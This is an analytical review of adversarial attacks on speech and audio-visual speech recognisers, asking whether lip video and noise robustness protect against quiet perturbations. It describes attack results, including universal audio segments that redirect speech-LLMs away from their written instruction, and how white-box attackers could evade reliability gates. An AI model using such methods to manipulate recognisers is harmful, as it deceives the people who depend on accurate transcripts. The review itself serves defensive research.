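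For eight of the nine Whisper models, the WER under attack at 40 dB was within ten points of the WER in white noise at 0 dB. This 40 dB difference is close to the 42 dB from the linear calculation, but the agreement is probably partly luck, because the recordings were much longer than a second and white noise at 0 dB also masks speech. The SpeechBrain model doesn't fit the pattern, since even the attack at 35 dB did less damage to it than the noise did.

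Robustness to noise can still help against an attack indirectly. Olivier and Raj added random noise to the sound before the base Whisper model transcribed it, a defence called randomised smoothing. This cut the WER under attack at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the WER without an attack from 3.4% to 9.6%. The added noise disrupts the perturbation's precise pattern, and a model that copes well with noise loses less accuracy when it is added.

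The noise added in smoothing can't be much quieter than the perturbation. In the attacks on speech language models in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), random noise began to undo the perturbation only when the two were of comparable size. Lip reading might correct some of the errors that the added noise causes, but this is an inference, because Olivier and Raj tested smoothing only without video.

### Attacks on newer recognisers

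Recognisers released since then have also been vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Shah and colleagues tested Canary and Parakeet, two recent Nvidia model families that are nearly as robust as Whisper to environmental noise. Attacks tailored to each recording raised Canary's word error rate by 61.7 percentage points and that of the two largest Parakeet models by about 70 points, averaged over signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB.

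Systems that use a language model as the decoder are also vulnerable. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes audio segments that work across many recordings. They can make such a system output nothing or perform a different task from the one in its written instruction, with a success rate above 95%. These attacks targeted audio-only models, but Llama-AVSR and similar audio-visual systems have the same general design.

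In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six attacks to raise the small Whisper model's WER from 4.75% to between 39.5% and 99.5%. They then tried adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. Four versions of it reduced the WER under a standard gradient attack from 61% to between 8% and 10%. These results probably overstate the protection, because the researchers optimised the attack on the original model and reused the same recordings to test the defended models. An attacker with access to a defended model could optimise against it directly.

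Even so, one attack kept the WER of the defended models between 67% and 71%. It alters a set of speech features and resynthesises the whole recording from them, rather than adding a faint signal to the original waveform. Robustness to faint additive perturbations evidently doesn't protect against every way of altering speech.

### The dispute in image recognition

Image recognition researchers have argued for years about whether robustness to noise and robustness to attack are linked. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, list Fawzi and colleagues among those who consider the two independent. They put *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) on the other side.

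The two papers have more in common than this suggests. Ford and colleagues start from the same linear geometry and use it to relate errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example:

distance to nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the model makes errors on 1% of noisy inputs, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise typically has length σ√d, or about 126σ for one second of speech. A 1% error rate in white noise therefore implies that a perturbation 54 times smaller than the noise, or 35 dB quieter, also causes an error.

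By the same formula, a large improvement on a noise benchmark can add little protection against an attack. If better training cuts the error rate in this noise a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the nearest error moves from 2.33σ to 3.72σ, so the attacker has to make the perturbation only 4 dB louder.

At a fixed error rate, a model that tolerates 1 dB more noise also tolerates a perturbation 1 dB louder. If the roughly 5 dB benefit of lip reading in babble carried over to perturbations, an attacker who needed a perturbation 40 dB below the speech to fool an audio-only model would need one 35 dB below it to fool an audio-visual model. This would protect the model only a little, since a perturbation 35 dB below the speech is still very quiet.

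Ford and colleagues found that image networks trained on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, came close to the linear relationship. Training on Gaussian noise, which is random in every direction, moderately improved robustness to attack, and adversarial training improved robustness to noise. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved robustness to noise either.

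But the link did not extend to every kind of corruption. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast, and it also worsened results on foggy images. One network trained to recognise handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations but performed no better in noise.

Fawzi and colleagues explain why a model can cope with loud random noise and still fail under a tiny perturbation. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that improving one kind of robustness often improves the other somewhat. But their strongest results are for Gaussian noise, while the main evidence that lip reading protects against noise comes from babble.

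### Training speech recognisers on noise

Pizzi and colleagues tested the link directly on audio-only speech recognisers. They trained four SpeechBrain architectures on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without augmentation, with recordings sped up or slowed down by 5%, and with these speed changes plus background noise and reverberation. They then ran 300 targeted white-box Carlini-Wagner attacks on each of the twelve models.

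Two of the architectures, seq2seq 1 and 2, used few pretrained parts. The wav2vec and Transformer models relied on them more. The table compares training without augmentation (left of each arrow) with the full combination (right).

| Architecture | WER in noise (%) | Attack success (%) | Peak of perturbation, dB below peak of speech | Segmental SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5 → 11.5 | 88.3 → 74.0 | 27.2 → 23.9 | 9.3 → 6.7 |
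| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1 → 14.4 | 98.3 → 96.0 | 42.0 → 37.7 | 19.4 → 15.9 |
| Wav2vec | 5.4 → 5.1 | 100 → 100 | 35.4 → 35.4 | 18.5 → 18.3 |
| Transformer | 19.9 → 18.9 | 100 → 100 | 56.3 → 54.9 | 28.9 → 27.6 |

Noise augmentation made the seq2seq models harder to attack. For seq2seq 1, 222 of the 300 attacks succeeded, compared with 265 without augmentation, and the peak perturbation was 3.3 dB higher. For seq2seq 2, nearly all the attacks still succeeded, but the perturbations were 4.3 dB louder. This is the clearest evidence in speech that robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations are connected.

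The wav2vec and Transformer results are at most weak evidence against a connection. Noise training hardly improved these two models in noise, so there was little extra robustness to carry over.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from noise. Speed changes alone forced the attacker to make perturbations 5.8 dB louder for wav2vec, while the full combination made no difference. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from more, and more varied, training data. Their experiment did not test noise without speed changes, so it can't separate the effects of noise and speed changes.

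Differences between architectures were much larger than the effect of noise training. Without augmentation, the Transformer and seq2seq 1 had almost the same WER in noise, but the successful perturbations were 29 dB quieter for the Transformer than for seq2seq 1 by the peak measure. The attack on the Transformer first succeeded after about 20 steps, compared with about 450 for seq2seq 1. Wav2vec was by far the best model in noise, but every attack on it succeeded. A recogniser's performance in noise was therefore a poor predictor of how easily an attacker could control it.

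The last two columns also show how much the reported loudness depends on the measure. For the Transformer without augmentation, the peak measure gives 56 dB, while the segmental SNR, which averages the ratio over short frames, gives 29 dB. Quiet frames lower the segmental figure because even a faint perturbation is relatively loud in them. Against seq2seq 1 with noise training, the segmental SNR was only 6.7 dB, so successful attacks did not always leave the signal almost intact, and some may have masked quiet parts of the speech.

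### Noise and attacks in one benchmark

*Speech Robust Bench* tested Whisper large and Wav2Vec 2.0 large, and the model that did better in noise did worse under attack. This reversal comes from averages over two collections of English speech and is less convincing when the collections are separated. The noise columns give the rise in WER, adjusted for how much the noise degraded the sound, and the attack columns give the rise in percentage points, averaged over SNRs from 10 to 40 dB.

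| Model | LibriSpeech: noise | LibriSpeech: attack | TED talks: noise | TED talks: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 2.0 | 43.6 | 2.5 | 63.6 |
| Canary | 3.0 | 61.7 | 3.1 | – |
| Whisper base | 6.6 | 96.7 | 5.8 | 80.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | 10.2 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| HuBERT XL | 11.1 | 54.4 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 14.4 | 44.3 | 12.9 | 17.9 |

On LibriSpeech, Whisper large and Wav2Vec 2.0 large did about equally badly under attack, although their performance in noise differed sevenfold. The reversal comes entirely from the TED talks, where attacks on the Wav2Vec and HuBERT models did much less damage than on LibriSpeech. The cause is unclear. An attack shows only the minimum extent of a model's vulnerability, so the limited damage could be due to a weak attack or a robust model.

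The "robust" version of Wav2Vec 2.0, trained on more varied recordings, is a closer comparison because it has the same number of parameters as the ordinary version. It did better than the ordinary version in noise on both collections, but under attack it did no better on the TED talks and 17 points worse on LibriSpeech.

Model size had a more consistent effect. Going from the base to the large Whisper model reduced the damage from noise and more than halved the damage from attacks on LibriSpeech. Shah and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust to both, while the amount of training data made only a minor difference. Models that were more accurate on clean speech also tended to be more robust, but the relationship was much weaker for attacks than for noise.

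## How much weight the recogniser gives to sound and to lips

Lip reading helps in noise partly because most audio-visual recognisers give less weight to the sound and more to the lips as the sound gets worse. An attack might not trigger this shift, because a perturbation 40 dB below the speech can cause many errors while leaving the sound close to a clean recording. Researchers have measured the shift only in noise, so its behaviour under attack can only be inferred from how models weight sound and lips.

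### Explicit stream weights

In older systems the balance was a number that designers could read off. One network estimates from the sound how probable each speech sound is at a given moment, and another does the same from the lips. The system then adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, with a weight λ for each stream:

score(s) = λ_sound · log p_sound(s) + λ_lips · log p_lips(s)

Suppose the speaker says "pack" and the system has to choose between p and t, which look different on the lips. The lip network gives p odds of 9 to 1 over t. Noise has made the audio ambiguous, so the sound network gives t odds of only 3 to 2 over p. With weights of 0.7 on sound and 0.3 on lips, the system chooses p. An attack could instead make the sound network give t a probability of 99%. With the same weights, the system would then choose t, and it would choose p only if the weight on sound dropped below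 about 0.32.

The simplest systems give sound and lips fixed weights. Dynamic weighting re-estimates the weights at every moment from measures of reliability. Some measures describe the recording, such as the estimated signal-to-noise ratio or the face detector's confidence. Others describe a network's output, such as its entropy, which is low when one candidate has nearly all the probability.

In *Large-vocabulary Audio-visual Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments*, Yu, Zeiler and Kolossa (2021) tested dynamic weighting on LRS2 with background noise from −9 to 9 dB. They also calculated "oracle" weights, chosen using the correct transcript, to find the best result that weighting could achieve. Their own method replaced the weighted sum with a recurrent network, which combined the probabilities and the reliability measures over time. The table gives the WER (%), and the average covers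 seven noise levels and clean sound.

| Method | −9 dB | 0 dB | Clean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 49.0 | 30.8 | 10.1 | 27.8 |
| Dynamic weights | 45.8 | 28.0 | 9.4 | 24.7 |
| Oracle weights | 30.3 | 21.3 | 7.5 | 17.1 |
| Recurrent network | 27.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Estimated weights removed only about a tenth of the errors, while oracle weights, which are set using the correct transcript, removed more than a third. The lip networks had error rates of 87% to 88% on their own, so the result depended heavily on knowing when to use them. Even in clean sound, oracle weights removed a quarter of the errors. Some of that gain must come from information about the transcript contained in the weights, but the recurrent network did nearly as well in clean sound without the transcript.

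### Attention and reliability scores

Most newer models have no explicit stream weight. The balance between sound and lips results from the many relevance weights that attention assigns, though designers still influence where that balance starts. In *M2S-AVSR*, as in Whisper-Flamingo, the gates that admit lip features begin near zero, so the model relies mainly on sound at first and uses lip features more only if training opens the gates.

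Su and colleagues tie the gate to an estimate of how uncertain the sound is. For each fragment of text, their system measures how widely the decoder's attention spreads over the audio frames. The result, S, is an entropy scaled to run from 0, when all the attention falls on one frame, to 1, when it is spread evenly. The system then multiplies the lip features by

gate = σ(a·S + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets a and b. In loud noise the attention spreads out and the gate opens. In nearly clean sound, Su and colleagues report, attention stays concentrated, which limits how much lip information gets in.

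Other models score each stream separately. In AV-RelScore, described in *Watch or Listen* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a small network gives every audio and video feature f a reliability score s between 0 and 1, and the model replaces f with f + f·s. A score of 0 leaves a feature unchanged, and a score of 1 doubles it. The scores can therefore weight one stream at most twice as heavily as the other and can never remove a stream, although later layers may amplify the difference. Xue and colleagues use the same formula for the audio, with scores that also depend on the lip movements.

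When Hong and colleagues covered the speaker's mouth with an object, the video scores fell, and they fell less when the object was beside the mouth. But the scores contributed little to accuracy. In babble at −5 dB, with the video also damaged, attention across the two streams cut the word error rate from 20.15% to 13.70%, and adding the scores cut it to 13.36%.

### Dividing the credit between sound and lips

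Cappellazzo and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much weight six recent models give to audio and to video. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who worked together. Here the players are pieces of audio and video, and the payoff is the log-probability of the fragment of text that the model produced.

Suppose there are only two players, sound and lips, and the log-probability of a fragment is −6 with neither stream, −1 with sound alone, −4 with lips alone and −0.5 with both. Adding sound raises it by 5 if sound comes first and by 3.5 if it comes second, so the credit for sound is the average, 4.25. Adding the lips raises it by 2 if they come first and by 0.5 if they come second, so their credit is 1.25. The credits sum to 5.5, the full improvement, and the share for sound is 4.25/5.5, or 77%.

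Cappellazzo and colleagues did this for each short stretch of sound and video. The Shapley value φ of a feature is its average effect on the log-probability over all the orders in which the features could be added. To leave a feature out, they set it to zero. The 50 tokens that Llama-AVSR uses for a two-second clip form about a quadrillion possible subsets, so they estimated the values from 2,000 samples. Two ways of sampling gave similar results. The audio share is then

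audio share = Σ|φ| over audio features / Σ|φ| over all features

with both sums running over every fragment of the transcript. The calculation uses the words the model produced, right or wrong, and never looks at the correct transcript.

The six models were AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo and three systems built on Llama. The Llama systems were Llama-AVSR; Omni-AVSR, which can also transcribe from audio or video alone; and Llama-SMoP, which routes audio and video tokens through shared sub-networks. On LRS3, sound had 63% to 73% of the credit in clean conditions for most of them, and 39% to 46% in babble at −10 dB. The audio share fell most in Whisper-Flamingo and AV-HuBERT, by 30 to 34 points, compared with 19 to 25 in the Llama systems. Nearly all of Whisper-Flamingo's drop came below 0 dB, from 66% to 40%, while AV-HuBERT's was more gradual.

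Auto-AVSR stayed near 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to the model's fusion step, which applies the same learned weights to the audio and video streams regardless of their quality.

Four of the models had versions for LRS2. The table gives their audio shares (%).

| SNR | Whisper-Flamingo | Llama-AVSR | Omni-AVSR | Auto-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 88.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 | 55.3 |
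| −5 dB | 90.2 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| 0 dB | 93.1 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| 5 dB | 94.2 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| 10 dB | 94.5 | 64.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| Clean | 94.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 56.5 |

Whisper-Flamingo hardly used the lips on LRS2, probably because its lip encoder was trained on LRS3 and worked poorly on television clips. In the other models, sound still had at least two fifths of the weight even at −10 dB. This may help explain why some combined models do worse than lip reading alone in very loud babble.

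At a given noise level, the balance between sound and lips barely depended on how hard a sentence was to recognise. Cappellazzo and colleagues grouped sentences by WER at two noise levels. In Omni-AVSR, the audio share across the groups was 45% to 46% at −10 dB and 60% to 65% at 2.5 dB. In Whisper-Flamingo, it was 38% to 45% at −10 dB and 67% to 70% at 2.5 dB.

The type of noise did matter. At the same SNR, music and environmental sounds changed the balance between sound and lips less than babble did, and caused far fewer errors. At −10 dB, error rates were 2.6% to 7.8% for these sounds, compared with 26% to 41% for babble. So the models seem to respond to how much of the speech the noise obscures, which SNR measures only roughly.

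The balance also changes within a sentence. In clean sound, the audio share rose from 65% at the start to 71% at the end in Whisper-Flamingo, and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR, while AV-HuBERT's stayed within three percentage points. These figures come from only the 20 longest recordings.

### Why training favours sound

A blunter test is to remove one stream. In clean conditions, the WER of all six models changed little without video, but for most of them it rose by a factor of ten to a hundred or more without sound. The four models trained only with both streams (Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP, Whisper-Flamingo and Auto-AVSR) failed almost completely without sound. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, whose training included transcribing from the lips alone, did better.

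This probably overstates how much the four models depend on sound, since they may have failed partly because they had never been given an empty audio stream before. The Shapley values have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they also rely on setting features to zero.

The bias towards sound arises because, as Shi and colleagues pointed out, a model can predict most words from clean sound alone. That leaves few errors from which the lip encoder can learn. In *How to Teach DNNs to Pay Attention to the Visual Modality*, Sterpu, Saam and Harte (2020) reported that their audio-visual model was at first no better than an audio-only one on LRS2. They traced this to the model's reliance on sound, which had kept it from learning useful lip features.

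A second input can also improve accuracy without filling gaps in the first. In *Analyzing Utility of Visual Context in Multimodal Speech Recognition Under Noisy Conditions*, Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze (2019) trained recognisers on spoken descriptions of photographs, with the photograph as the second input. The best model cut WER from 25.1% to 20.9%. When they replaced the colour words in the audio with silence, no model recovered a colour that the audio-only model had missed. Swapping in an unrelated photograph raised the error rate by only about half a percentage point, so most of the improvement can't have come from what the picture showed. Lips are much better evidence about words than photographs are, but the experiment is a good reason not to infer from a lower WER that a model is using its second input properly.

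### Would a quiet attack trigger the shift?

Attacks on Whisper succeeded at signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 35 to 45 dB. A perturbation at 35 dB has about 300 times less power than babble at 10 dB. On LRS2, even that babble lowered the audio share from its level in clean sound by only 0.9 points in Llama-AVSR and by 0.2 points or less in the other three models. If the weighting follows the noise level, a perturbation this quiet should leave it where it is in clean speech, with most of the weight on the audio, which the attacker controls. The results on recognition difficulty support this, because they suggest that errors alone don't shift the weighting.

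The main weakness of this inference is that "nearly clean" describes the waveform, while models set their weights from features inside the network, where a faint perturbation can cause a large change. An untargeted attack that scrambles these features might affect the later layers as loud noise would, and so shift weight to the lips after all. There is some evidence that slight damage can be enough. In *Multimodal Integration for Large-Vocabulary Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Yu, Zeiler and Kolossa (2020) report that reliability measures let their systems benefit strongly from the lips whenever the audio was even slightly distorted, though they tested ordinary distortion. A targeted attack pushes the features towards those of other words, and it may succeed best when the features resemble clear speech.

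If an attacker has white-box access, the optimiser will tend to avoid perturbations that make the model rely more on the lips, because these make the correct words more probable and worsen the attack's loss. This can happen even if the attacker never thought about the weighting. An attacker can also target the weighting directly. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this in models that answer questions about video, using perturbations meant to raise attention to the audio. The models were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and a reliability measure based on entropy would miss errors of this kind.

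Measuring the audio share under attack would be worthwhile, but the standard calculation could mislead. It explains the words the model produced, which are wrong after a successful attack. It also ignores signs, so lip features that make the false word less probable count as much as audio features that make it more probable. A large share for the lips could therefore mean that they almost blocked the attack or that they helped it. Signed values for the correct word, calculated before and after the attack, would be more informative.

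The share of credit given to sound or lips also doesn't measure how close a decision was. In Auto-AVSR, the lips get about 43% of the credit in clean sound, yet the model fails almost completely without audio. Lips can also help without any shift in the balance. Lin and Harte found that they gave Auto-AVSR a gain of 2.5 to 3.7 dB in pink noise, although its balance stays the same at every level of babble. AV-RelScore, which uses scores designed to shift the balance, gained about the same amount, 2.3 dB on LRS3 and 4.0 dB on LRS2.

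A model that doesn't shift weight to the lips under attack would therefore still use them as much as it does in clean speech. It would lose only the extra benefit that the shift gives in noise. Nobody has measured that benefit, so the loss is hard to estimate. It is probably smaller for Auto-AVSR, which doesn't shift weight to the lips in noise, than for AV-HuBERT or Whisper-Flamingo.

### Getting models to use the lips more

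One common remedy is modality dropout, which hides one of the streams from the model in some training examples. Its effect depends heavily on which stream is hidden. Many developers hide video frames so that the model still works when the camera fails. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, found that this increases the bias towards sound. They trained Mandarin recognisers with up to 70% of the video frames hidden. As that proportion rose, the models' transcripts and internal features became more like those of an audio-only recogniser, and their accuracy with complete video fell.

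To prevent this, Dai and colleagues first trained a model on complete video, then trained a second on incomplete video while keeping its internal features close to those of the first. They also note that in earlier studies, hiding the dominant stream, which is sound in the case of speech, reduced the bias and slightly improved accuracy on complete input. *Recurrent Neural Network Transducer for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) describes a model trained with the audio hidden 30% of the time, and concludes that networks learn more easily from sound than from lips unless dropout forces them to use the lips.

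Hiding the sound during training should produce better lip features, which would be useful under any attack. It may do less to shift weight from sound to lips, because a model can learn to rely on the lips when the sound is absent, which is easy to detect, and still rely on the sound whenever it seems to contain clear speech.

Similarly, adding lip reading as a training task can reduce errors, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will give the lips more weight. Sterpu and colleagues trained their network to predict both the transcript and, from the video, movements of the face around the lips. This reduced errors by 7% to 30%, depending on the noise level, and also helped a second architecture. Omni-AVSR trained on lip reading as a separate task, yet its audio share on LRS3 was higher than those of the other two Llama systems. It had also trained on audio-only recognition, which Cappellazzo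 and colleagues think reinforced its bias towards audio.

Reliability scores adjust the weighting, but developers have built them to detect ordinary damage. *DoubleHelix* (2026) goes beyond reweighting by using the lips to repair the audio features, but only when the model detects that they are degraded. An attack that avoids detection would get past both the scores and the repair.

*Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* proposes a correction that needs no further training. At each step the model makes two predictions, one from both streams and one from sound alone, and combines them as

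score = (1 + λ) · log p_both − λ · log p_sound

This correction favours words that become more probable when lip video is added to the sound. Suppose that under attack the model gives the true word a probability of 40% and a false word 60% from sound and lips together, but 5% and 95% from sound alone. The model picks the false word without the correction, but picks the true word if λ is more than about 0.16.

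The paper sets λ at 0.3 but multiplies it by three factors between 0 and 1. One is high when attention to the audio is above its average for the sentence so far, another when that attention is widely spread, and the third when the two predictions disagree moderately. In the example, the disagreement factor is about 0.38. If the other two are at their neutral value of 0.5, the effective λ is only about 0.03 and the false word scores highest. The concentrated attention typical of clean sound would make the effective λ even lower.

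These factors work well in noise. For Llama-AVSR, they reduced WER from 3.67% to 3.30% at 0 dB and from 0.95% to 0.82% in clean sound. Against a quiet attack, a fixed λ might work better, and it need not raise WER much in clean sound. With λ fixed at 0.2, which would be enough in the example, WER in clean sound was 0.90%, still slightly better than with no correction. Fixing λ at 0.5 raised it to 1.30%.

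Su and colleagues' system has another step that doesn't depend on how noisy the sound seems. After the recogniser produces a list of candidate transcripts, a language model scores them for how well they fit the lip movements. At 0 dB, removing this step raised the WER from 1.7% to 5.5%. But the step can only choose among the candidates it receives, so it would fail if an attack removed every good transcript from the list.

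All of these mechanisms are computed from the input, so a white-box attacker can include them in the optimisation. The attacker would look for a perturbation that changes the recognised words while keeping the reliability score high, the attention concentrated or the good candidates off the list. Each extra condition could require a louder perturbation, but the published tests of these mechanisms cover only noise and damaged video, so they don't show how much louder.

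## When unaltered lip video can block an attack on the sound

An audio-only attack leaves the lip video unaltered (premise 3), but the video won't necessarily reduce errors. That depends on whether the true word and the false one look different on the lips, and on how much the visual evidence can offset the attack's change to the audio evidence.

### An example with "pat", "cat" and "bat"

Suppose a speaker says "pat" and an attacker wants the recogniser to write "cat". The lips close for the p in "pat" but not for the c in "cat", so the two words look different. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses a Microsoft scheme that sorts English speech sounds into 21 visemes. The scheme puts the first sounds of "pat", "bat" and "mat" in one viseme and the first sound of "cat" in another.

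The numbers in this example are invented. A log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one word over another. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the speaker said the first word. Say that clean sound favours "pat" over "cat" by 8, or about 3,000 to 1, and that the lips favour it by 3, or about 20 to 1. The model gives the sound a weight λ and the lips the rest:

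score = λ · 8 + (1 − λ) · 3

It writes "pat" as long as the score is positive. If an attack lowers the sound evidence by m, the score reaches zero when

m = 8 + 3 · (1 − λ)/λ

For "bat", assume that the sound again favours "pat" by 8 but the lips favour neither word.

| Weight on sound | Score for "pat" over "cat" before the attack | Shift needed to get "cat" | Shift needed to get "bat" |
|---|---|---|---|
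| 1 (no video) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 6.25 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 12.5 | 8 |

The weights of 0.65 and 0.40 are close to the shares of credit that Cappellazzo and colleagues measured for audio in clean sound and in very loud babble, although a share of credit is not the same as a weight.

To change "pat" to "cat" without video, the attacker only has to cancel the sound's evidence for "pat". With video, the altered sound also has to favour "cat", by about 5 to 1 when sound has a weight of 0.65 and 90 to 1 when it has a weight of 0.40. Video doesn't help against a change to "bat", which looks the same as "pat" on the lips. Reducing the weight on sound shrinks the evidence for "pat" and the attacker's change to it by the same factor, so the attacker still needs a shift of 8. The surrounding words may rule out "bat", but they can do that for an audio-only model too.

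Lip video should therefore help more against a targeted attack than an untargeted one, because a targeted attack usually needs words that look different on the lips from those spoken. An untargeted attack can substitute words that look the same, and these errors can still do harm. For example, changing b to p in the six-word GRID command "place blue in b 7 please" would alter the command without conflicting with the lip video.

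Lip evidence can even favour the attacker's word. *The Lipreading Gap* tested four lip-reading models on 2,189 isolated words. Their errors correlated more with a word's rarity in the training text (0.35 on average) than with how hard people found it to lip-read (0.22). For example, AV-HuBERT read "acupuncture" as "anthropology". If the true word is rare and the attacker's word is common, the lip evidence might be −1 instead of 3. At a weight of 0.65, the attacker would then need a shift of 7.5, less than without video.

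### The same example in decibels

In the linear calculation used earlier to compare noise with attacks, the amplitude needed for either to succeed is proportional to the shift it has to produce, though random noise needs roughly √d times the amplitude of an attack. If lip video multiplies the required shift by r, it multiplies the tolerable amplitude of both attacks and noise by r, a gain of 20 · log₁₀(r) decibels.

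In the example, the gain is 1.6 dB at a weight of 0.65 and 3.9 dB at a weight of 0.40. If the lip video doubled the required shift, the gain would be 6 dB. An audio-only model that fails in white noise at 0 dB and under attack at 42 dB would, with that 6 dB gain, fail at −6 dB and 36 dB. So under fixed weights, the argument from noise is right that lip video gives the same benefit in decibels against an attack as against noise.

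But the perturbation would still be very quiet, as in the earlier example of a 5 dB gain. The lips would have to raise the required shift from 8 to 80 to force the attacker from 42 dB down to 22 dB, where listeners might start to notice the perturbation. With a weight of 0.40 on sound, that would take lip evidence of 48 instead of 3, or odds of about 10²¹ to 1.

The gain is even smaller when the lips help with only some of the words in a sentence. Suppose the attacker needs to change six words, and three need a shift of 12.5 while the other three need a shift of 8. The words occupy different parts of the recording, so the energies of the perturbations add. The total energy is 1.72 times what it would be without video, so the gain falls from 3.9 dB to 2.4 dB.

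Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, proved a more general version of this result for classifiers with two input streams. For an attack on the sound alone, it gives

size of perturbation ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the margins by which the sound and the video favour the correct answer over its closest rival, and c₁ and c₂ are their weights in the model. β is a constant preference for one answer, and τ₁ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the sound margin. No perturbation smaller than the bound can succeed, though the smallest successful one may be larger than the bound. With c₁ = 0.65 and τ₁ = 1, the bound for "pat" and "cat" is 6.25/0.65, or about 9.6, as before.

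The formula also suggests a defence that doesn't depend on the lips. Halving τ₁, by making the sound encoder less sensitive, would double the bound, an increase of 6 dB. Unlike lip video, this would protect "pat" from being changed to "bat" as well as to "cat".

### When the sound changes how the model uses the lips

The calculation assumes that the video contributes a fixed amount. Once a model mixes the streams, altered sound can change what later layers extract from the lip features. Suppose the lip evidence falls by k for every unit by which the attack lowers the sound evidence. The attack then succeeds when

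λ(8 − m) + (1 − λ)(3 − k·m) = 0

With λ = 0.65 and k = 0.5, the required shift is 7.6, compared with 8 without video, so adding lip video makes the model easier to fool. The two models are equally easy to fool when k is 3/8, regardless of the weight λ. In general, lip video protects the model only if the attack reduces the lip evidence by a smaller proportion than it reduces the sound evidence.

Random noise does not particularly tend to weaken both, but an optimiser searches for perturbations that do. The gain in decibels can therefore be smaller under attack than in noise, or even negative. It could also be larger if the altered sound happened to make the model rely more on the lips.

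In all six recognisers that Cappellazzo and colleagues studied, the sound can change how the lip video affects the transcript. AV-HuBERT and Auto-AVSR merge the two streams and process the result in shared layers. In the Llama systems, every audio and video token can affect the processing of later ones. Whisper-Flamingo keeps the streams separate longest, but its decoder already has information from the sound when it weights the lip vectors. The decoder also uses the text it has produced so far, so one false word can change how it processes the lip video afterwards.

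A model that processes each stream separately can still be vulnerable. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked models that recognise kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound. One model concatenated the features of the three streams before its final layers. Another averaged the outputs of three separately trained networks, so a change to the sound could not affect the other two outputs. Attacking only the sound reduced the share of verbs identified correctly from 59.0% to 0.1% with concatenation and from 56.8% to 0.4% with averaging.

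Averaging failed because there was no limit on how high the sound network could score a wrong answer. Averaging did slightly better when the attacker had to steer the model towards the action in another, randomly chosen clip, identifying 22.6% of verbs correctly, compared with 15.9% for concatenation.

### What it would cost to ignore the sound

Capping the sound's contribution to the score can block an attack of any loudness. At a weight of 0.40, the lips contribute 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the score for "pat" over "cat". If the sound could never contribute more than 1.7 in either direction, no perturbation could produce "cat". But clean sound could then never correct the lips when they favoured the wrong word by more than 1.7. The cap also does nothing for "pat" and "bat", because the lips contribute nothing and even a small contribution from the sound decides between them. Any model that needs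 sound to separate look-alike words has this weakness.

How much such a cap harms recognition depends on how often lip reading is wrong. The table gives the word error rate (WER), in percent, of three recognisers from lips alone in the benchmark by Jain and Harte. The last column gives the range of their WERs from sound alone.

| Speech | Auto-AVSR, lips | AV-HuBERT, lips | Llama-AVSR, lips | Sound alone |
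|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (LRS3) | 19.1 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 0.7–2.0 |
| Television (LRS2) | 14.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 1.5–8.3 |
| Read sentences, trained lipspeakers | 25.9 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 4.1–11.1 |
| Read sentences, volunteers | 45.6 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 6.6–16.8 |
| Six-word commands (GRID) | 66.5 | 83.8 | 116.4 | 12.6–42.4 |
| Video calls | 110.1 | 92.5 | 311.5 | 25.4–88.0 |

On TED talks, a recogniser that switched to lip reading under attack would get between a fifth and a third of the words wrong. That is poor, but the Whisper models that Olivier and Raj tested had error rates of 34% or more on audiobook recordings under attacks at 40 dB. Lip reading would be useless on video calls, where Llama-AVSR's error rate exceeds 300% because it transcribes short replies such as "yeah" as long invented sentences.

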